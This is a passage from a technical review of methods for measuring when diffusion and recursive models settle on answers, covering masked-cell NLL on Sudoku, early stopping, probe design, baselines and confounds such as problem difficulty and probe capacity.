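In *No Compute Left Behind*, Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fixed the answer's position in advance by laying out the output as a stretch of masks for the reasoning, the phrase "The answer is", and ten masks for the answer. They call this reasoning-as-infilling. Because the model predicts the ten answer positions at every step, a researcher can follow its uncertainty about the answer while it is still filling in the reasoning.

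They measured this uncertainty by entropy. The model gives a separate distribution for each answer position, so the entropy of the answer as a whole is not directly available, but it cannot exceed the sum of the separate entropies:

$$H(\mathbf{a}\mid \mathbf{r},\mathbf{c})\;\le\;\sum_{j} H(a_j\mid \mathbf{r},\mathbf{c})$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the answer, $\mathbf{r}$ is the reasoning visible so far, and $\mathbf{c}$ is the question and the fixed phrase. When the sum fell below a chosen threshold, the sampler skipped the rest of the reasoning. Without early stopping, each output took 256 runs of the model, one per token.

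| Model and task | Threshold | Average runs with early stopping | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 0.1 | 193 | 79.4% | 78.6% |
| LLaDA, MATH500 | 0.3 | 221 | 33.4% | 31.9% |
| Dream, GSM8K | 0.7 | 225 | 79.8% | 76.7% |
| Dream, MATH500 | 0.7 | 245 | 35.6% | 33.2% |

On GSM8K, LLaDA used three-quarters of its normal number of runs and lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. It saved less on MATH500, a set of harder math problems. Dream saved less than LLaDA and lost more accuracy, even with a looser threshold. Horvitz and colleagues suggest this may be because Dream's developers adapted it from a left-to-right model.

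These stopping points come much later than Li and colleagues' first matches, but the results are compatible because a first match requires only that the right tokens rank first, whereas early stopping requires the uncertainty to have almost disappeared from all ten positions. The layout also changed the output, raising LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.6% to 79.4% even without early stopping.

In a further experiment, Horvitz and colleagues used a score that is almost the NLL of the masked answer. It is the summed log-probability of the correct answer tokens $a_j^{*}$:

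$$\phi=\sum_{j}\ln p_\theta(a_j=a_j^{*}\mid \mathbf{r},\mathbf{c})$$

Reversing the sign of $\phi$ gives the sum of the NLLs over the answer positions. The researchers computed $\phi$ at intermediate points as LLaDA generated solutions to the GSM8K test problems from left to right. These values correlated more strongly with whether the finished solution was correct than the scores of a separate seven-billion-parameter model trained to judge reasoning steps did. The entropy sum correlated only weakly with correctness.

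The comparison with the judging model is uneven because $\phi$ uses the correct answer, which the judge isn't given. The experiment also reports correlations, not NLL values, so it doesn't show how much probability LLaDA gave the right answer at any stage. The visible reasoning grew throughout, and a half-written solution may already contain the last intermediate result, or even the answer itself, which the model would only have to copy. The result supports using $\phi$ to score a readable partial solution, but it is much weaker evidence about computation at the masked answer positions.

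### Predicting whether the output will be correct

In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) trained probes to predict from hidden states whether the finished output would be correct, but these probes do not identify the answer.

They ran LLaDA and Dream for 128 steps and took hidden states at seven of them, including the first and the last. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states within four regions of the output and fitted a logistic regression to each region. They report the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct output above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance. (The abbreviation is ambiguous in this field: *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses it for the area under a curve that tracks how far a single run has converged.)

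| Task | AUC before any output token is visible | Best AUC later in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data in JSON format | 0.78–0.80 | about 0.04 higher |
| GSM8K mathematics | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Short Python programs | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 |

The ranges cover the two models. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached 0.53 to 0.58, slightly above 0.5 because the researchers picked the best of many probes. On the JSON task, which mainly tests structure, the signal was strong from the start and barely changed. On the other three tasks, it rose by about 0.08 to 0.11.

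Chiu and Liu attribute the signal at step 0 to the difficulty of the prompt. When they probed Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, at the last token of the same prompts, the AUC was similar on most tasks. On JSON it was 0.74, a little lower than for the diffusion models. They also started five runs of each JSON problem with different random seeds and used the probe after one step to choose which to finish. This did not improve accuracy, so the early signal did not distinguish good runs from bad runs of the same problem.

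The later rise is harder to attribute to prompt difficulty alone, but the visible tokens changed throughout the run. Neither model keeps its hidden states between steps, so any gain in the probe's performance from one step to the next must have come through committed tokens. By the final checkpoint, the model computed its hidden states from an almost complete output. Dream's results on the science questions fit this explanation, since the AUC was roughly flat for most of the run and then jumped from 0.61 to 0.71 at the last step.

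A probe on the hidden states did better than one given only surface features, such as the output's length and format markers, in seven of the eight combinations of task and model. The hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about whether a partly written solution is correct. Chiu and Liu acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether the gain is specific to diffusion or would appear in any model that refines its output repeatedly. They also cite earlier work in which correct answers appeared partway through a run and the model later overwrote them, so a promising intermediate state doesn't guarantee a correct final answer.

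Comparing cells within one puzzle rules out differences in difficulty between puzzles as an explanation. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) did this with a trained probe on four-by-four Sudoku. On 73 finished boards that contained both right and wrong digits, the probe ranked correct cells above wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.489 for the model's confidence. Hidden states can therefore separate right from wrong digits where the model's confidence cannot. The model had already filled these cells, so the result does not show how early an answer appears.

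### Sudoku with the clues held fixed

*Universal Transformers Need Memory* (Sapunov, 2026) shows a model's predictions improving while its input stays the same. The model is a universal transformer with 3.2 million parameters that runs one block of layers up to 18 times and predicts all 81 cells of a Sudoku at once. It never fills in a digit between passes, so each pass works from the same clues.

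On one puzzle with 23 clues, the number of correct cells rose from 31 to 53, 60, 74 and finally all 81. These totals include the clues, which the model only has to copy. After the first pass, it had 8 of the 58 blanks right, when random guessing would get about 6, so very little of the answer could be read that early. At the next point shown, it had 30 right. The later gains came from computation alone.

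On a second puzzle, which had 60 blanks, the model still had only 43 of the 81 cells right after 18 passes, with errors concentrated where the solution needed long chains of deduction. The best versions of the model solved about 57% of the test puzzles. Sapunov ran one version for 36 passes, twice as many as in training, and the share it solved rose from 52% to 66%. With still more passes, it fell to 64%.

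These results come from puzzles outside the training set. That matters because when Sapunov trained the model on only 1,000 puzzles and rearranged copies of them, it solved every training puzzle but just 8.1% of new ones. A reading taken on the training puzzles would have looked perfect. By the middle passes, attention between cells matched rows, columns and blocks, which is consistent with some use of the rules. But predictions read at the cells show only part of the computation, because some of it runs through extra memory vectors that belong to no cell. Without those vectors, the model solved only 2.5% of the puzzles.

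*Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* measures something similar over many puzzles, scoring whether the whole board is right. Its model loops a six-layer network and then fills every blank at once, so it can't use one digit it has written to work out another, and all its information comes from the clues. The number of loops fell gradually from ten to one during training, and the table shows the results when the researchers varied it after training.

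| Loops before the single commit | Valid boards | Average number of missing digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 33.6 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 16.1 |
| 5 | 63.6% | 3.8 |
| 7 | 89.8% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 94.2% | 0.7 |
| 15 | 95.0% | 0.6 |

The last column converts the paper's measure of rule violations into the number of digits missing from the 27 rows, columns and blocks. That number halved between one loop and three, even though the share of valid boards barely changed.

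The non-recursive model of the same size produced valid boards 85.0% of the time with ten commits, which take the same number of passes through the network as ten loops. It did worse than ten loops on the original clues, even though it could use the digits from earlier commits as new clues. It solved no puzzles with one commit but produced valid boards 95.8% of the time with 40, so a model may still solve a puzzle by filling cells gradually even when its predictions from the original clues are weak.

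Depth alone does not explain the result. A non-recursive model with 30 layers, the same effective depth as five loops, solved only 0.2% of the boards in one commit, against 63.6% for the looped model. Training also made a large difference. After ten loops and one commit, a model trained with ten loops throughout produced valid boards 46.4% of the time, compared with 89.0% for one trained with five throughout and 94.2% for the model in the table. How early the answer can be read therefore depends on how the network was trained, as well as on the difficulty of the puzzles.

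These success rates can't be converted into NLLs, because the sampler sharpened the probabilities of the two most likely digits and then chose between them. In *Recursive Scaling*'s test on boards whose solutions were all known, the sampler instead drew digits from the model's full distribution. On the boards with 48 blanks and one solution, a single commit succeeded 0.4% of the time after one loop, 50.3% after three, 89.9% after five and 97.9% after ten.

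In this test, the chance of completing a board is $e^{-S}$, where $S$ is the sum of its cells' NLLs. Averaging over boards gives a lower bound on the mean of $S$:

$$\mathbb{E}[S]\;\ge\;-\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-S}\big]$$

The mean NLL per cell was therefore at least about 0.115 after one loop and at least 0.0004 after ten. The true means could be much higher, because a few boards with confident mistakes would raise the mean NLL but hardly change the success rate. The paper's prediction error measures $S$ directly on these boards.

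Few other studies report NLL at masked positions while keeping the visible tokens fixed. Lee, Hong and colleagues did so for their looped text model, but they scored ordinary passages, where the visible words often don't determine the missing ones. Horvitz and colleagues' $\phi$ uses the right quantity on problems with definite answers, but the visible reasoning changes. Rozonover and colleagues train on the NLL at masked positions but judge their Sudoku models by whether the models complete the board.

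On larger boards, a single commit can also fail by mixing digits from different solutions. *Recursive Scaling* also tested 25-by-25 Sudokus with randomly chosen blanks. With 70% of the cells blank, a model with three loops completed every board in one commit. With 90% blank, it completed 1.4% in one commit and 52.2% in a hundred commits. Some of these boards may have several solutions because they have so few clues. The successes may not depend on the rules of Sudoku alone, because every board was a rearrangement of one base grid. A model could learn that shared pattern and use it to predict digits that the rules would leave open.

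## How can the structure of the answer lower the score?

A model can give the correct tokens high probability without solving the problem, because format, constraints and token frequencies make answers partly predictable. An NLL on masked cells therefore means little without a much simpler guesser's score on the same cells for comparison.

### Crossing out digits

When a row of a Sudoku shows eight digits, the remaining cell must hold the missing digit. A program with only that rule gives the missing digit a probability of 1 and scores zero, whereas an even spread over nine digits scores 2.197 nats. A model that scores two nats lower than the even spread on such cells might have learned nothing else about Sudoku.

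A fairer baseline spreads the probability evenly over the digits that the cell's row, column and block still allow. With $k$ digits allowed, the correct one gets a probability of $1/k$ and the cell scores $\ln k$. For the three masked cells of the earlier worked example, the comparison looks like this:

| Masked cell | Digits allowed | Baseline NLL | Model's NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, last cell | 4 | 0 | 0.105 |
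| Top row, third cell | 3 or 4 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Third row, third cell | 4 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Mean | | 0.231 | 0.728 |

The model's mean score of 0.728 is about half the 1.386 of an even spread over four digits, but three times the score of a program that only crosses out digits. In the one cell that crossing out leaves open, the model does no better than a coin toss.

The comparison depends on which rules the baseline contains. A slightly stronger rule also settles the open cell. The top row is missing a 3, and the last cell can't hold it because its column already has one. A baseline with this rule would score zero on the whole board. Beating a baseline shows only that the model does more than apply that baseline's rules, so it helps to report several baselines of increasing strength.

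### Digits revealed from the solution

Researchers often make test boards by revealing correct digits, which keeps the original solution valid. Revealing these digits can also remove the hardest part of solving the board.

Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, measured how large this effect can be. One of their tasks is Countdown, in which a model gets four numbers and a target and has to write a chain of arithmetic steps that reaches the target. To make 96 from 13, 28, 31 and 86, it can write 28 + 86 = 114, 31 − 13 = 18, and 114 − 18 = 96. A masked diffusion model with 17.8 million parameters wrote a valid chain for 53.0% of the test puzzles from the input alone. When the researchers revealed a random half of the tokens in a correct chain, it completed 99.7%. A version trained with a different scheme went from 31.7% to 99.2%.

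Much of the difficulty in Countdown is choosing which numbers to combine, and a visible 114 reveals the first choice. These results are rates of valid solutions, not NLLs, but a low NLL on half-revealed answers also wouldn't show whether the model can find a solution itself.

Sudoku has the same problem when a puzzle needs trial and error. Revealing one digit that a solver could find only by guessing may leave a board that the solver can finish with simple rules. Even letting the sampler choose the cells and filling them with correct digits leaks information, because it corrects any wrong digit the model would have written.

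The score is cleanest when the model is given only the original clues. If a study needs fuller boards, it can limit the revealed digits to those that simple rules already determine, and recompute the crossing-out baseline on every board. It should also count how often a revealed digit differed from the one the model would have written.

Extra digits don't always help. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) studied the hierarchical reasoning model, a recursive network that isn't a masked diffusion model. It solved 55.0% of a very hard set of Sudokus. On boards with only a row or a single cell blank, it kept the right answer only about 75% of the time, and sometimes it failed completely with one cell missing. The network had trained only on very hard puzzles. When Ren and Liu added partly revealed copies of those puzzles to the training data, the failures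 on easy boards disappeared and accuracy on the hard set rose to 59.9%.

A high NLL on a nearly full board may therefore mean only that the board is unlike the training data. This should happen less often with masked diffusion models, because their training covers almost every level of masking.

### Cells that leave the average

The mean can also change because the set of masked cells changes, even if the model's predictions stay the same. If the sampler commits the cell where the model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.9, the mean rises from 0.728 over three cells to 1.040 over the remaining two. If it instead commits the cell where that probability was 0.25, the mean falls to 0.399.

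Many samplers commit the most confident predictions first, so the cells that remain tend to have higher scores and the raw mean tends to understate progress. Suppose the model gives the correct digits in three masked cells probabilities of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.25. The sampler commits the first digit, and the other two probabilities rise to 0.80 and 0.40. The mean over the cells still masked at each step falls by 0.158, from 0.728 to 0.570. The mean over only the two remaining cells falls from 1.040 to 0.570, about three times as much.

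To avoid this, a researcher can choose the cells before the run and score the same ones at every step. It is better to choose them at random and stop the sampler from committing them until the measurement is over. Using the cells still masked at the end is less satisfactory, because which cells those are depends on the model's own uncertainty. Keeping the chosen cells masked changes the run a little, since the model has to fill the other cells without those digits.

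### Format, length and copied clues

Many Sudoku networks output all 81 cells, including the clues. On a board with 23 clues, a network that copied the clues perfectly and gave all nine digits equal probability in the 58 blanks would score 1.573 averaged over the whole board, compared with 2.197 averaged over the blanks.

Cells that only repeat the input can lower the average score, and they can make up more than half of an answer. In Kim and No's maze task, the model must reproduce a 21-by-21 grid and mark which open cells lie on the path from start to goal. Mazes of this type have 199 open cells, including the start and the goal, so 244 of the 441 answer cells only repeat the input. A model that copied those with certainty and gave each of the two options probability one half in the remaining cells would average 0.310 nats per cell. Kim and No avoid this problem by counting a maze as solved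 only if every cell is right.

In text, padding has a similar effect. Suppose an answer has ten masked positions, the correct answer is a two-digit number, and padding fills the other eight. A model that gives each correct digit a probability of 0.1 and each padding token 0.999 would average 0.461 nats per position. This is equivalent to a geometric mean probability of 0.63, even though the model's digit predictions are no better than chance.

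Token frequencies also lower the score. If 80% of the open cells in a set of mazes are off the path, a model that always gives "off the path" a probability of 0.8 averages 0.500 nats over those cells, compared with 0.693 for a model that always gives it a probability of 0.5.

Leaving out copied and padding positions removes the first two effects. To account for the frequencies, a researcher can count how often each token appears at each position in the training answers, score the test answers with those frequencies, and report how much the model improves on that baseline.

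Format can also confound a trained probe. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 750 questions from three test sets, one each for deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation). A linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-14B, a left-to-right model, distinguished the three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy. They then used regression to remove the parts of the hidden states predictable from the test set, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy on what remained was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance.

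This shows that the 100% was not evidence of separate kinds of reasoning, though the hidden states may still distinguish them. Each kind of reasoning came from its own test set, so removing the test set also removed the label. The probe's accuracy would have dropped to about chance whether or not the model reasoned differently in the three cases. To separate format from reasoning, the same format has to occur with different labels. This is easy in Sudoku, because two puzzles can have clues in the same squares but different solutions.

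### Easy and hard problems

A low early NLL often accompanies a correct final answer because easy puzzles produce both. Suppose a model gets nine cells right and one wrong on an easy board, and one right and nine wrong on a hard board. A predictor based only on which board a cell is on gives every easy-board cell the same high score and every hard-board cell the same low score. Of the 100 ways to pair a right cell with a wrong one, 81 take the right cell from the easy board and the wrong cell from the hard board, so the predictor ranks them correctly. It ranks one pair wrongly, and the other 18 are ties within a board, which count half. The AUROC is therefore 0.90, although the predictor cannot distinguish right cells from wrong ones on the same board.

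Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs whose members come from the same problem. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.18, the AUROC within boards is exactly 0.5, and the AUROC between boards is 81/82. With many problems, $\lambda$ is usually small, so the pooled AUROC depends almost entirely on differences between problems.

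Bulut tested whether this explains published findings that hidden states near the start of a response predict whether it will be correct. A left-to-right model with seven billion parameters attempted each of 128 mathematics problems 256 times. A probe on the first four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, its AUROC within problems was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). The within-problem AUROC was also indistinguishable from chance at every later point tested, up to 512 tokens.

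A second analysis used 192,315 responses from DeepSeek-R1, another left-to-right model. Bulut predicted whether each response was correct from how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. These predictions reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the response itself.

There was some information about individual attempts on three of the 22 problems, all with few failures, where probes fitted to each problem separately reached 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. On two of these problems, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, so the probes may have detected that the model was about to answer without reasoning.

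*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* found a signal that still separates wrong cells from correct ones within a single board. In a version of LLaDA trained further on Sudoku, a probe for wrong digits had an AUROC of 0.838 over cells from all boards pooled, compared with 0.685 for the model's confidence. Within boards, a trained detector still reached 0.817, but confidence fell to 0.489. Catching every wrong cell on a typical board would require rechecking one correct cell when following the detector's ranking, compared with three when following confidence.

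The two pairs of figures aren't strictly comparable, because the within-board comparison used a separate detector and covered only boards with both right and wrong cells. The contrast still matters for the NLL probe, because confidence and NLL come from the same output layer. The model's confidence seems to have predicted errors mostly by distinguishing hard boards from easy ones.

The same study also tested the probe on masked cells just before the model filled them. The probe's AUROC was 0.866, compared with 0.732 for confidence, but these figures again pool all the boards.

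Comparing cells within a board removes differences between puzzles but not between cells. Some cells have more clues around them than others, and a detector could do well by recognising those cells. Ruling this out would require comparing right and wrong cells that are equally hard to deduce.

### Familiar layouts

A model may also have learned particular grids, or a particular way of presenting them. Swapping two digits everywhere in a Sudoku leaves its logic unchanged. Here the small board appears beside a copy in which 3 and 4 have changed places:

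```
1 2 _ _      1 2 _ _
3 4 1 2      4 3 1 2
2 1 _ 3      2 1 _ 4
4 3 2 1      3 4 2 1
```

The harder cell in the top row now holds 4 instead of 3. A model that relies only on the rules should give the 4 the same probability it gave the 3. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) writes this condition as $f(\pi(X))=\pi(f(X))$, where $\pi$ is the swap and $f$ is the model, and proposes a network that always satisfies it. Such a network would pass any relabelling test whatever it had learned, so passing is not evidence of what it has learned.

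Other changes preserve the logic: swapping rows within a band of three, swapping whole bands, doing the same with columns, and flipping the grid along its diagonal. Together with relabelling, they turn a typical nine-by-nine puzzle into about 1.2 trillion versions, so a test puzzle that looks new may be a disguised copy of a training puzzle. Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of about 4.25 million puzzles, is split to prevent this. According to *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (2026), none of these changes turns any of the 3.83 million training puzzles into any of the 423,000 test puzzles. *What Does a Discrete Diffusion Model Learn?* (2026) splits that test set again in the same way, so that no puzzle used to test a model is a disguised copy of one used to tune it.

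Hong, Kim and colleagues report in *Beyond Raw Competence* that diffusion language models solved Sudokus in the usual layout but failed badly on geometrically transformed versions of the same puzzles. They attribute this to the models' position encoding, which treats the grid as a single line of cells. Training on solving steps greatly helped the models solve puzzles, but they performed consistently across layouts only when also trained on transformed grids.

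*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* measured the effect of relabelling on its recursive network. The network got 85.7% of boards right when it solved each one once, and 99.3% when it solved 1,024 relabelled versions of each and kept the answer it was most confident in. If the digits' names made no difference, it would have solved either all versions of a board or none, and the extra versions wouldn't have helped. This sensitivity doesn't prove memorisation, because a network can learn the rules and still apply them less reliably to some arrangements of digits than to others.

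For an NLL, this suggests averaging each puzzle's score over a sample of relabelled and rearranged versions and reporting the spread. A wide spread means a low score on one version may be luck. A narrow spread is weak evidence on its own if training included the same transformations, because the model could have memorised a puzzle in all its forms. Sapunov's network solved every puzzle in a small, rearranged training set but few new ones, so the test puzzles also have to be new, not rearranged versions of training puzzles.

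### Digits that look easy

In addition, a rule that almost always works can give a very low NLL and still fail on exactly the cases that need reasoning. These two sums differ by a single digit in the second number:

```
  3526        3526
+ 1475      + 1473
------      ------
  5001        4999
```

In both the tens and hundreds columns, the digits add up to 9, so each column passes on any carry it receives. Kim and No call a run of such columns a carry chain, and they call the column to its left, here the thousands, the chain head. The thousands digits add up to 4, so the answer begins with 4 or 5, depending on whether the units column at the other end of the chain produces a carry.

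Long chains are rare because two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten. A rule that uses only the next three columns to the right therefore determines the carry 99.9% of the time. If it splits its probability evenly between two digits in the remaining cases, its mean NLL is 0.0007 nats. A model using this rule would seem to have mastered carrying, but its NLL would be 0.693 nats at the head of every chain of three or more columns.

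Real models can do worse than that, because they may be confident where the rule leaves a digit undecided. Kim and No gave LLaDA 200 additions of 32-digit numbers with chains of 28 columns. LLaDA got 183 right when the sampler committed the most confident digit first, and all 200 right when it filled in the answer from right to left, the order in which carries travel.

Of the 17 wrong answers, 15 had a wrong digit at the chain head. LLaDA gave these wrong digits a mean probability of 0.96, and the sampler committed them while about half of the chain was still masked. The correct digits therefore had a mean probability of at most 0.04, so their mean NLL was at least 3.2. The test set's mean NLL would have revealed these errors only if the set had enough long chains for them to affect it.

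Correct guesses are harder to detect. Kim and No also trained a small model on partial answers that showed the positions easiest for the model to predict. In 751 test cases, it committed the chain head before any digit in the chain. Its digit always matched the rule of assuming an incoming carry if the column's own digits add up to 10 or more, and none if they add up to 8 or less. The rule has no basis in arithmetic, because a column's own digits don't affect the carry it receives. It gave the right digit 441 times and the wrong one 310 times.

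The sampler chose these digits because the model was more confident in them than in any others still masked. Anyone who saw only the 441 correct ones would conclude that the model had computed the carry in advance. Grouping additions by chain length shows the failure, and matched pairs like the one above directly test whether the model traced the carry. If it did, changing a digit at the far end of the chain should shift the model's probability at the head to the new correct digit.

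Filling in the most confident cells first can be harmless on other tasks. On Sudoku-Extreme, Kim and No's standard model filled 62.9% of the blank cells correctly in that order, and 57.8% in a conventional solver's order. They suggest that confident digits in Sudoku give reliable constraints on the rest of the board.

### Grouping cells by solving depth

Chain length separates additions that need only a local rule from those that need a long series of steps. For Sudoku, a reference solver can provide a similar measure. In each round, it fills every cell that its rules determine from the digits already on the board. A cell's solving depth is the round in which the solver fills it. On the small board, a solver that only crosses out digits fills two cells in the first round (depth 1) and the harder one in the second (depth 2).

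Suppose a masked diffusion model sees only the original clues. If it only crosses out digits, its NLL will be near zero at depth 1 and higher from depth 2 on. If it can carry out three rounds of deduction internally, its NLL will stay near zero until depth 4. The depth at which NLL rises therefore gives an estimate of how many successive rounds of deduction the model completes before filling in any cells.

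Deeper cells may also have more allowed digits, which raises their scores regardless of depth. Comparing only cells with the same number of allowed digits removes this effect. For example, when two digits are allowed, crossing out gives a score of 0.693 at every depth greater than 1. A model that scores well below that at depth 3 must be using something other than crossing out.

*Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Gupta, Satwik and colleagues, 2026) groups cells this way but measures accuracy instead of NLL. It compares a standard masked diffusion model with one that first predicts each cell's depth group, then its digit. The paper's solver numbers its rounds from zero.

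| Solver round that determines the cell | Standard model | Model that predicts depth first |
|---|---|---|
| Clues and round 0 | 99.76% | 100.00% |
| Round 1 | 99.59% | 99.99% |
| Round 2 | 99.29% | 99.98% |
| Round 3 | 98.73% | 99.92% |
| Rounds 4–5 | 96.77% | 99.45% |
| Round 6 or later, or never | 78.78% | 86.57% |

The errors are concentrated in the last group, which a single average would hide. But accuracy here is measured on finished boards, and by the time the model filled a round 3 cell, it may already have filled in the digits that made that cell easy. The high accuracy up to round 5 therefore doesn't show that the model deduced those cells from the original clues.

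The order of filling also affects these figures. Gupta and colleagues examined 287 puzzles that only the second model solved consistently. In 131 of them, the standard model's first error was to fill a cell before simple rules had determined it, while the second model waited until only one digit was possible. Grouping the NLL by depth on the original clues would avoid both problems.

*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* comes closer to this, because its networks receive only the clues and repeatedly update their internal state. It grades the depth of a whole board by the number of rounds its solver needs. For the simpler of its two networks, deeper boards took more updates to become correct and stay correct, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The paper compares this to carrying out the deductions one after another. Deep boards may also have fewer clues, so a stricter test would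 compare boards with equal numbers of clues.

For the recursive network, the correlation was only 0.32, but this doesn't rule out step-by-step deduction. The network solved most boards in its first stage, and each stage contains many updates, so the deductions may have happened within that stage.

Depth always depends on the reference solver. When the solver in that study gets stuck, it reveals one correct digit and continues, so the depth of any later cell counts only the work done after that digit was revealed. Grouping such cells separately would be safer.

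Kim and No instead classify cells by the hardest technique needed. The easiest cells have only one possible digit, harder ones require patterns that link several cells, and their solver can settle the hardest only by trial and error. This differs from depth, because a cell can need many rounds of an easy technique or one round of a hard one. Their standard model filled 62.9% of all blank cells correctly, but only 40.7% in puzzles where at least 95% of the blanks needed trial and error. Even 40.7% isn't evidence of search, since a guess between two or three remaining digits would be right a third to half of the time.

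### Counting puzzles, not cells

A study of 100 puzzles with 50 blanks each has 5,000 scores, but not 5,000 independent pieces of evidence. The cells of a puzzle share the same clues, and one mistaken deduction can spoil many of them. If $n$ is the number of cells, $m$ the number per puzzle and $r$ the correlation between scores in the same puzzle, the effective sample size for the mean is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

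With a correlation of only 0.2, the 5,000 cells provide about as much information as 463 independent cells. An error bar that treats all 5,000 as independent would be too narrow by a factor of 3.3.

The usual remedy is to resample puzzles. The researcher draws 100 puzzles at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all the cells of each one drawn, and recomputes the score. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives an interval. To compare two loop counts, the researcher takes the difference in score on each puzzle and resamples those differences. Relabelled versions of a puzzle have to be drawn together with the original, because they all count as one puzzle.

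*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* follows this method. Its AUROC of 0.838 came from 1,416 cells, and resampling the puzzles gave an interval of 0.793 to 0.881. That interval doesn't include variation from retraining the probe. The paper also put all the cells of a puzzle in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe could not learn about a test board from other cells on it. Bulut's pooled AUROC of 0.849 had a wide interval, 0.735 to 0.919, because the 1,024 attempts came from only 128 problems.

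Averaging over puzzles can also hide how the score changes within each one. Ren and Liu found that the hierarchical reasoning model's mean loss fell smoothly with each pass through the network. On individual puzzles, the loss typically dropped quickly at first and then stayed level for many passes. It later fell suddenly to zero on some puzzles and never did on others. The average looked gradual because the sudden drops came at different times. A smooth fall in the mean NLL is therefore no evidence that the model improves each answer gradually.

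## Could a trained probe be solving the problem itself?

A simple rule, such as crossing out digits, can give a low score without any deeper deduction by the model. With a trained probe, the model may not even apply that rule, because its hidden states usually contain the clues and the probe may learn to work out part of the answer from them.

### How a probe can do part of the work

To fit a probe, a researcher runs the model on many puzzles and saves the hidden state $h$ at each masked cell, together with the correct digit. A linear probe computes one score per digit and converts the scores to probabilities:

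$$q=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to lower the NLL of the correct digits, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new puzzles. A nonlinear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), has its own layers between the hidden state and the scores.

Even a linear probe can do some deduction. Suppose the hidden state at a masked cell of the small board contains four numbers, one per digit, each equal to 1 if that digit is visible in the cell's row, column or block and 0 otherwise. The model has gathered the clues but deduced nothing from them. A probe that multiplies each number by −10 to get that digit's score will give 4 a probability above 0.999 in the last cell of the top row, because 1, 2 and 3 are all visible. In the harder cell beside it, 3 and 4 get about 0.5 each. The probe itself has crossed out the visible digits, and it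 scores the same as the crossing-out baseline.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the hidden states preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Sudoku networks do preserve much of the input. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, fitted linear probes to the hierarchical reasoning model, the recursive network that Ren and Liu also studied. After the first of its 16 stages, a probe on a cell's hidden state predicted with 99.6% accuracy whether the cell was a clue.

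### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang address this by giving the probe a second task, called a control task, that only the probe could have learned. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned every distinct word a random label from the same 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Nothing in ELMo's training would have led it to encode these labels, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

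| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 on the control task, so its tiny advantage on the real task may come from its greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking the MLP restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

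Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present. Similarly, a probe's NLL on masked cells might fall from one layer to the next because the clues have become easier for the probe to read, even if the model has deduced nothing more.

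*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas its control-task label never changes. The best strategy on the control task is therefore pure memorisation, unlike on the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe reached 74.5% on a control task, which made the probe look unselective even though the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states cannot contain the information needed for random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states. A complicated probe adds bits, much as a long program does in Finzi and colleagues' measure.

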